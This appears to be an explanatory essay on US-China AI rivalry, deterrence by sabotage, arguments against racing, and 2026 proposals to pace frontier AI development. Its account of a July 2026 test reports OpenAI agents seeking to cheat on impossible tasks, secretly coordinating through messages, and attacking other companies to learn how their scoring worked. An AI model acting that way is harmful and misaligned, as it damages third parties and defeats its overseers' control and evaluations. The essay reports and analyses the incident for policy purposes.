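Under nuclear deterrence, if the loss from retaliation is a hundred times the gain from attacking, a 1% chance of retaliation is enough to deter. Sabotage threatens only the project, so if superintelligence is worth ten times as much as the project cost, rivals need a better than 91% chance of stopping it. A state can also try again, and if sabotage works 80% of the time, the chance that at least one of three attempts escapes sabotage is about 49%.

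Earlier attacks on weapons programmes mostly delayed them rather than ending them. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran went on to install many more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq started a larger and more secret programme. A delay may be enough if the states use it to negotiate, and Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. They also argue that a state could not easily protect its project by building underground, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be open to spies and hackers.

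*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), would deter offenders by adding stronger threats. Its responses escalate from espionage through covert interference and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to threats against things unrelated to AI. The more severe responses deter better but are more likely to start a war. Three researchers at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, objected in March 2025 that comparing MAIM with mutual assured destruction is misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack, whereas MAIM threatens an attack to prevent someone from developing a technology. That is closer to bombing a rival's nuclear programme, which the United States considered doing to the Soviet Union and China but never did.

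Covert interference, lower on the escalation ladder, is less likely to start a war because the victim may not know that it happened, but for the same reason it may not deter anyone. A victim who blames bad luck will start again. Training runs also fail on their own, so a nervous government may mistake a fault for an attack, much as American officers in 1979 mistook a training scenario for incoming missiles.

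Governments would also need to agree on what they are deterring. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish research that AI does alone from research in which it assists people. In practice, AI's share of the work rises gradually, with no clear point where one becomes the other. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that the threat of sabotage could work only with clearer and earlier limits. An earlier limit is easier to enforce because the project is less advanced, but it forbids more useful work, so states will be slower to accept it.

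Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered such criticisms later in 2025 in the essay *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that deterrence can survive some uncertainty about what rivals are doing and where the limits lie, as it did in the Cold War, and that the alternatives are worse. The first argument is partly right, since a cautious government may stay well within limits it is unsure of. But a government that believes it is close to winning may not be cautious, and nuclear deterrence could tolerate vague limits largely because the punishment was so extreme. The second argument is a fair challenge to anyone who favours a race, but a weaker one to anyone who favours a verified agreement, because MAIM would need much the same inspections.

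Rivals probably could disrupt an open, concentrated bid for superintelligence, and that possibility gives both governments a reason to talk before starting one. But the disruption is not certain, so "assured malfunction" is too strong a name for it.

### The case against racing

Two philosophical papers use the premises of the argument for a lead to argue against seeking one. Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational and know this. They reason that if the United States were about to get superintelligence, it would soon be able to disable a rival's nuclear forces, which are the rival's only guarantee of survival. A rival that learned of this might risk a limited war rather than wait for certain defeat.

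They see three ways a race might avoid this. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no one to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rival might think it could still win, in which case the race is close and nobody has time for safety. Espionage could also erase the American lead, and preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

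The same premises imply a greater danger from accidents. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and a decisive advantage is most likely if progress is too fast for safety research to keep up. Katzke and Futerman add that winning the race would give a few Americans as much power over their own country as over everyone else's, which might end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

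Supporters of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Taking these dangers into account, Katzke and Futerman instead describe a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will. The table compares their illustrative values with those that *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses to represent the case for racing.

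| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 10 |
| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Let t be the chance that the other side holds back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10t on average and racing is worth 2t + (1 − t), or 1 + t, so holding back is better when t is above one ninth, or about 11%. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 3t on average and racing is worth 2 + 2t, so racing is better whatever the value of t.

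The 11% figure holds only if winning alone is worth 2, barely better than both sides racing. If it were worth 8, each side would need to be more than 33% sure that the other would hold back, and at 9.5, more than 67%. Someone who thinks the winner could control its AI and would face no attack can therefore accept the reasoning and still want to race. The papers' argument depends on winning being nearly as dangerous as losing.

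Katzke and Futerman also show why a state might race despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they hold back, which they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. It would hold back if an agreement with inspections cut the 20% to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman think inspection is feasible because a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from ordinary commercial AI. Arnold's doubts about MAIM apply here, since inspectors, like spies, would have to recognise such a project.

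Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go further and question the premises. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. They argue that the first state to build it might not gain a decisive advantage, so winning the race may be worth less than it seems. They also list five ways in which a race could cause a catastrophe, including a preventive war, misuse by the winner and a slow transfer of power to machines. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be about 14%, and ruling out one of the five would leave most of that risk.

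They accept that racing may be justified against an opponent who is certain to race, but say that nobody can be certain of this and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. In 2025 they did not think a race to AGI had begun, although the American government had already put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan. Supporters of speed also have an argument that does not depend on rivalry: researchers learn to make advanced AI safe mainly by studying it. This is a reason to continue research, but not to rush it.

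Neither paper shows that chip controls are a mistake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count slowing a rival as part of racing only when a state also refuses to slow itself. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a bid for superintelligence from the more common American aim of staying generally ahead in technology. A government could restrict chips without seeking a decisive advantage, and offer to let others verify this. But Beijing cannot tell from the controls alone what the government intends.

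### The incident hotline

The two governments took a small step towards discussing such fears when Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. They agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares to a nuclear hotline. The American text calls it a channel for "SI incidents", because the Trump administration now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI. Before the summit, officials had discussed sharing information about risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

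Neither government's announcement of the channel defined what counts as an incident or named the office that would answer a message. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, describes the Chinese statement on the summit as light on details. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

A channel between Washington and Beijing could be most useful when an AI system does damage that nobody ordered. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 attacked a company based in the United States. If similar agents attacked a Chinese bank, Beijing would want to know within hours whether Washington was responsible, and a prompt admission that it was an accident might prevent retaliation. Agreeing beforehand on what evidence to send would help, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility.

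Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. The United States and China have had military hotlines since 2008, but these have worked poorly. When an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. The new channel will also do little about a secret project or an act of sabotage, since the government responsible would have strong reason to deny it.

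## Slowing frontier AI research in 2026

In the summer of 2026, people at the leading AI companies began calling for slower progress to give developers more time to prevent accidents. They were alarmed that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building its successors, and that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company without being told to.

### What set off the calls

Developers have used AI for years to write code and filter data. Researchers call it recursive self-improvement when AI does enough of the research to speed up the development of better AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) attributes AI's much faster progress since about the summer of 2026 mainly to this process. Each model helps to produce the next one sooner, which leaves less time to test each one.

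People disagree about how fast this will go. In November METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published an assessment of how far AI had automated Anthropic's research. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, took it as substantial evidence that superintelligence was less than two years away. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated research, but thought its effect on the overall speed of AI development was less clear.

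In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a test of hacking skill in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks and, while looking for ways to cheat, discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents did so, and about 700 of those took part in the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scoring worked. They recognised that this was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group.

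OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the agents had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, and Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training. The investigators saw more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, and earlier incidents during training were outside their remit. They say the redactions omitted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

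The attack is also evidence against one of OpenAI's founding ideas, Greg Brockman's hope in 2016 that many agents of similar capability would keep any bad one in check. At the height of the attack, more than 90% of the agents using the message board joined in. They came from only a few models and had the same goal, so this is weak evidence about how agents from rival companies would behave. But it fits Nick Bostrom's warning that AIs copied from one design may share a flaw.

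The Hugging Face attack did little lasting harm, but Amodei worried that a more capable group with similar motives could, within 6 to 12 months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He said that similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

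### From an open letter to proposed laws

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It urged the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signers, who included senior executives, wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary, but were not asking for one immediately (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI endorsed the idea in similar terms, saying the world might need to slow AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

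In September Amodei argued that it was time to slow down. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or seriously deceive anyone, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought that if slowing down gave researchers an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

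He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

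At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Audits alone do not slow a company's research, but enforcing a limit on its pace would require something like them.

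Amodei's second essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, appeared on 30 November and outlined a law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models.
- Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
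- After developing a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models.
- The government would be able to pace the frontier more generally. Amodei favours blocking models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei still opposed a halt, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

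Anthropic also decided on its own to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones, and to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

### What one company gains by slowing alone

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though it thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small largely because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

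Waiting periods have a larger effect. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. The table combines their figures with Lifland's.

| Waiting period | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
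|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | about 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

The wait applies to each new model in turn, so the total delay can exceed one waiting period. But the total is less than the sum of the waits, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Even so, four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wants.

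These figures don't account for a close rival's response, which could reduce the benefit further. Suppose the leader would reach a dangerous capability on a certain date and its closest rival would reach it g weeks later. If only the leader delays, by D weeks, the capability is first reached D or g weeks later than it would have been, whichever is smaller. The delay therefore gains no time if the two are exactly at parity. If the rival is two weeks behind, a six-week delay postpones the danger by two weeks and puts the rival four weeks ahead.

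The same applies to larger groups. If all American companies slowed together, the nearest Chinese company would limit how much time they gained. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably gain a couple of years. Slowing alone is therefore nearly useless when rivals are at parity, and each wider agreement gains roughly the time that the best developer outside it needs to catch up.

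This may understate what the leader can achieve, because laggards often learn from it. If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones would have less to distil or steal. A company's restraint may also persuade others to follow, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He says that when job candidates chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice and told the companies they had turned down, those companies became more interested in the practice. This is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice, but rivals would have to sacrifice much more to follow a company that gave up several months of progress.

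### Agreeing to slow down together

If all companies slow by the same proportion, their ranking stays the same. Amodei's waiting period would instead tend to narrow the gap between them. As Anthropic applies it, the wait covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company that was behind could use a new model at once if it only matched the leader's. A narrower gap need not make companies reckless if they all face the same limit, and in one of the formal race models safe development ends in parity for this reason. But the leader has to trust that a rival that catches up will then stop and wait too.

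Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. An outsider could not tell whether a company was using a new model for research or only testing it, but an evaluator who can read the company's internal messages and see what its computers are doing might. The evaluators would also need some protection against a company that limits their access once they find something embarrassing.

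Companies may not be free to make such an agreement on their own. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination would need government help.

They also need to agree on what to limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what pacing means, which lets supporters promise benefits that would never arrive and opponents attack proposals nobody has made. Leicht expects governments to attempt it anyway and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has prepared a better one.

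A waiting period requires someone to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable than the last, and a company could avoid it by making many small improvements. A rule that blocks unsafe models requires an even harder judgement. Lifland thinks governments should be able to block them but expects disputes every time they do, because the science of assessing these risks is poor. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for research. Evaluators could measure that more easily, although a company might still find ways to do more research with the same number of chips.

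China is a much larger problem because American law cannot place evaluators in Chinese companies. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, recommends using the existing talks between the two governments to draft common guidelines and prepare ways to verify them, so that the governments could reach an agreement faster if both came to want one. Amodei also supports talks and welcomed the incident hotline, but he insists on keeping the export controls on chips. China would then be agreeing to slow down while the United States kept trying to hold it back, which resembles the position Baruch offered Stalin in 1946.

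Anthropic has argued that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it keeps its advantage in computing power. A country that is behind and has little hope of winning may prefer a deal, but if it fears domination, it may think that a deal preserving the gap would only delay its defeat.

### Whether the United States can afford it

Amodei and his critics at the AI Futures Project both want to slow down without letting China win. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that the United States can do this because its main advantage over China is in computing power. It leads by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much computing power for AI. An earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put the ratio at about ten to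 one and used it to argue that safety rules would not decide the race.

Parrack uses "pacing" to mean running AI research below its maximum speed while continuing to sell and use AI. One of Parrack's arguments is that a sprint may not be faster. OpenAI had lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and had notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. A steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give American companies time to improve their security, which matters because they can quickly lose a research lead if a foreign government is able to steal a model's weights.

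The main calculation compares individual companies. A leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. Doubling the number of AI researchers and experiments does not double the speed of research, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

That is close to the square root of 3.5. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, an American company could cut the computing power it spends on research to 29% of its present level and still match the speed of its Chinese counterpart. Its research would run at about 53% of full speed, so a year's work would take almost two. This would provide roughly the lower end of what Amodei asks for without giving up the lead, and would free most of the company's chips for safety work or for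 customers. The calculation assumes that China continues at the same speed and that the square-root rule holds over such a large change.

Parrack also argues that parity in research would still leave the United States far stronger, because it could run nine times as many copies of equally good AI. If China has 1 unit of computing power and the United States has 9, China could put half of its unit into research and an American company could match it. That would leave the United States with 8.5 units for everything else and China with 0.5, a ratio of about 17 to 1. If four American companies each matched China's research, the ratio would fall to 14 to 1. This advantage would help most where numbers count, such as in finding flaws in software, and less against a pathogen, since no number of AI workers can vaccinate people instantly.

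Parrack considers three objections. The first is that China might pool its computing power while American companies keep theirs separate. If four American companies had equal shares, each would have 2.25 times as much as a single Chinese project. Under the square-root rule, their research would be about 1.5 times as fast. They could still slow down without falling behind, but not by as much.

The second is that the export controls might fail during the slowdown, which is more serious because the whole argument depends on them. If China's computing power tripled and America's stayed the same, the advantage of the leading American companies over the leading Chinese ones would shrink from 3.5 times to less than 1.2 times, and the difference in speed would almost vanish. A slowdown meant to last several years would therefore need regular checks on where the chips are going.

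The third is that the United States might misjudge the gap and let China pull ahead. A country with far more chips could probably recover by speeding up again if it noticed in time. It would not have that chance if a small lead could quickly become decisive, or if China's advance came from a method that used little computing power and left few signs.

Parrack's analysis is a good answer to the claim that any slowdown would let China win, but it is less useful for persuading China to join one. An American slowdown that still left the United States with 17 times as much AI to deploy would do little to reassure the Chinese government if it fears American domination. The analysis also supports only a modest slowdown. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead would last, and so would require an international agreement. Lifland would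 pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume it slowly if negotiations failed.

### A halt that also bans research

Proposals for such an agreement predate the events of 2026. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) sets out a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based partly on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) produced a more detailed plan. It combines slowing research with restricting knowledge, and the halt could last for decades.

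The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and monitoring, and below 10²² they would be free to proceed. DeepSeek's R1 and the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models from 2025 each used four or five times the upper limit, and the largest training runs have used more than a hundred times the limit. People could continue to use existing models.

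The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to check how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. At typical efficiency, training on 16 H100s would reach the lower threshold in under three weeks but take about five years to reach the upper one. The rule would therefore not prevent all unapproved training, but it would prevent anyone from secretly training a large model on one small cluster.

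These limits would lose their effect unless research were also restricted. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over four years, which the law would permit. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone produced about two years' worth of savings.

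The agreement would therefore ban research that advances general AI or makes violations harder to detect, while allowing narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think the ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and use intelligence services. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only known methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

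A government could feasibly watch tens of thousands of people, but that many people would find it hard to keep a secret. In 1940 Gregory Breit needed the help of only a few journal editors to keep fission research quiet. AI researchers can publish a method on the internet in minutes, and a good idea may fit on a page. The ban would work better against large teams, whose experiments need monitored chips, than against a lone theorist.

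Timing may be a greater weakness. The plan mainly restricts training and places few limits on the use of existing models. Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that this would not be enough once models could do much of AI research, because those models could find more efficient methods even if nobody trained a larger one. Amodei's account of 2026 suggests that models are at or near this point. A halt agreed now might also have to control how people use existing models, which would be more intrusive and harder to verify.

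Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough to sign. They propose to begin with openness and confidence-building and add restrictions as concern grows. They list drawbacks including the loss of useful AI, the end of America's technological lead and the risk that inspections reveal secrets. If a country broke the agreement, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its projects. At that stage the plan depends on much the same threats as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, although a clear legal limit would make a violation easier to recognise.

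Some opponents think a halt might be impossible to reverse. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on enormous investment, which would collapse during a pause and be hard to revive. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Investors might well leave, but chips and published knowledge would remain, and demand for AI would not disappear. A slow restart would also be much less of a drawback for anyone who expects to need decades of safety research.

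### Who would gain from slower progress

Amodei notes that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the leading companies. Tests, audits and resident evaluators would also cost large companies a smaller share of their revenue than they would cost small ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the November announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the plan to ruin the company.

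The details of Amodei's proposal weaken the charge of regulatory capture. The waiting period would restrain the leading companies more than those behind them. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm even if they obeyed the federal rules. A company seeking protection from competitors and lawsuits would be unlikely to ask for either provision. The risk of capture is greater later, when officials have to decide which models are safe enough and the companies employ most of the experts.

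Other critics think the companies are asking too little of themselves. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström took Amodei's first essay as an offer to slow to 50, but revised this to 85 after the second essay. If six more generations of Claude were enough to reach extremely dangerous capabilities, waiting 14 days after each would delay them by at most 84 days. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and considers even the best of those practices inadequate.

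Amodei would presumably reply that he is asking for a law because voluntary measures are not enough. The Accord is also voluntary, and a company could abandon it under commercial pressure. Axios described the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. On that view, the short waiting period is a sign of the problem that legislation is supposed to solve, and weak evidence of how much Anthropic would accept if its rivals were also bound.

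A slowdown could also concentrate power. Under MIRI's plan, the United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and their governments would monitor researchers and most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse this power, but argue that without an agreement, one to ten people at a private company might control superintelligence. This comparison is convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon and expects it to obey its makers. Someone who doubts either would think the agreement gives governments new surveillance powers to prevent something unlikely.

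Milder forms of pacing create a smaller version of the same problem. If a government blocks a model's release but lets the company keep using it internally, a few people will have exclusive access to the best AI for longer. Tom Davidson and his co-authors thought this was one of the conditions that could make a coup possible. Amodei's proposal partly addresses this, since the government could also block internal use and outside evaluators would be watching. Giving courts, legislators and auditors access too would help most if it began while the release was blocked.
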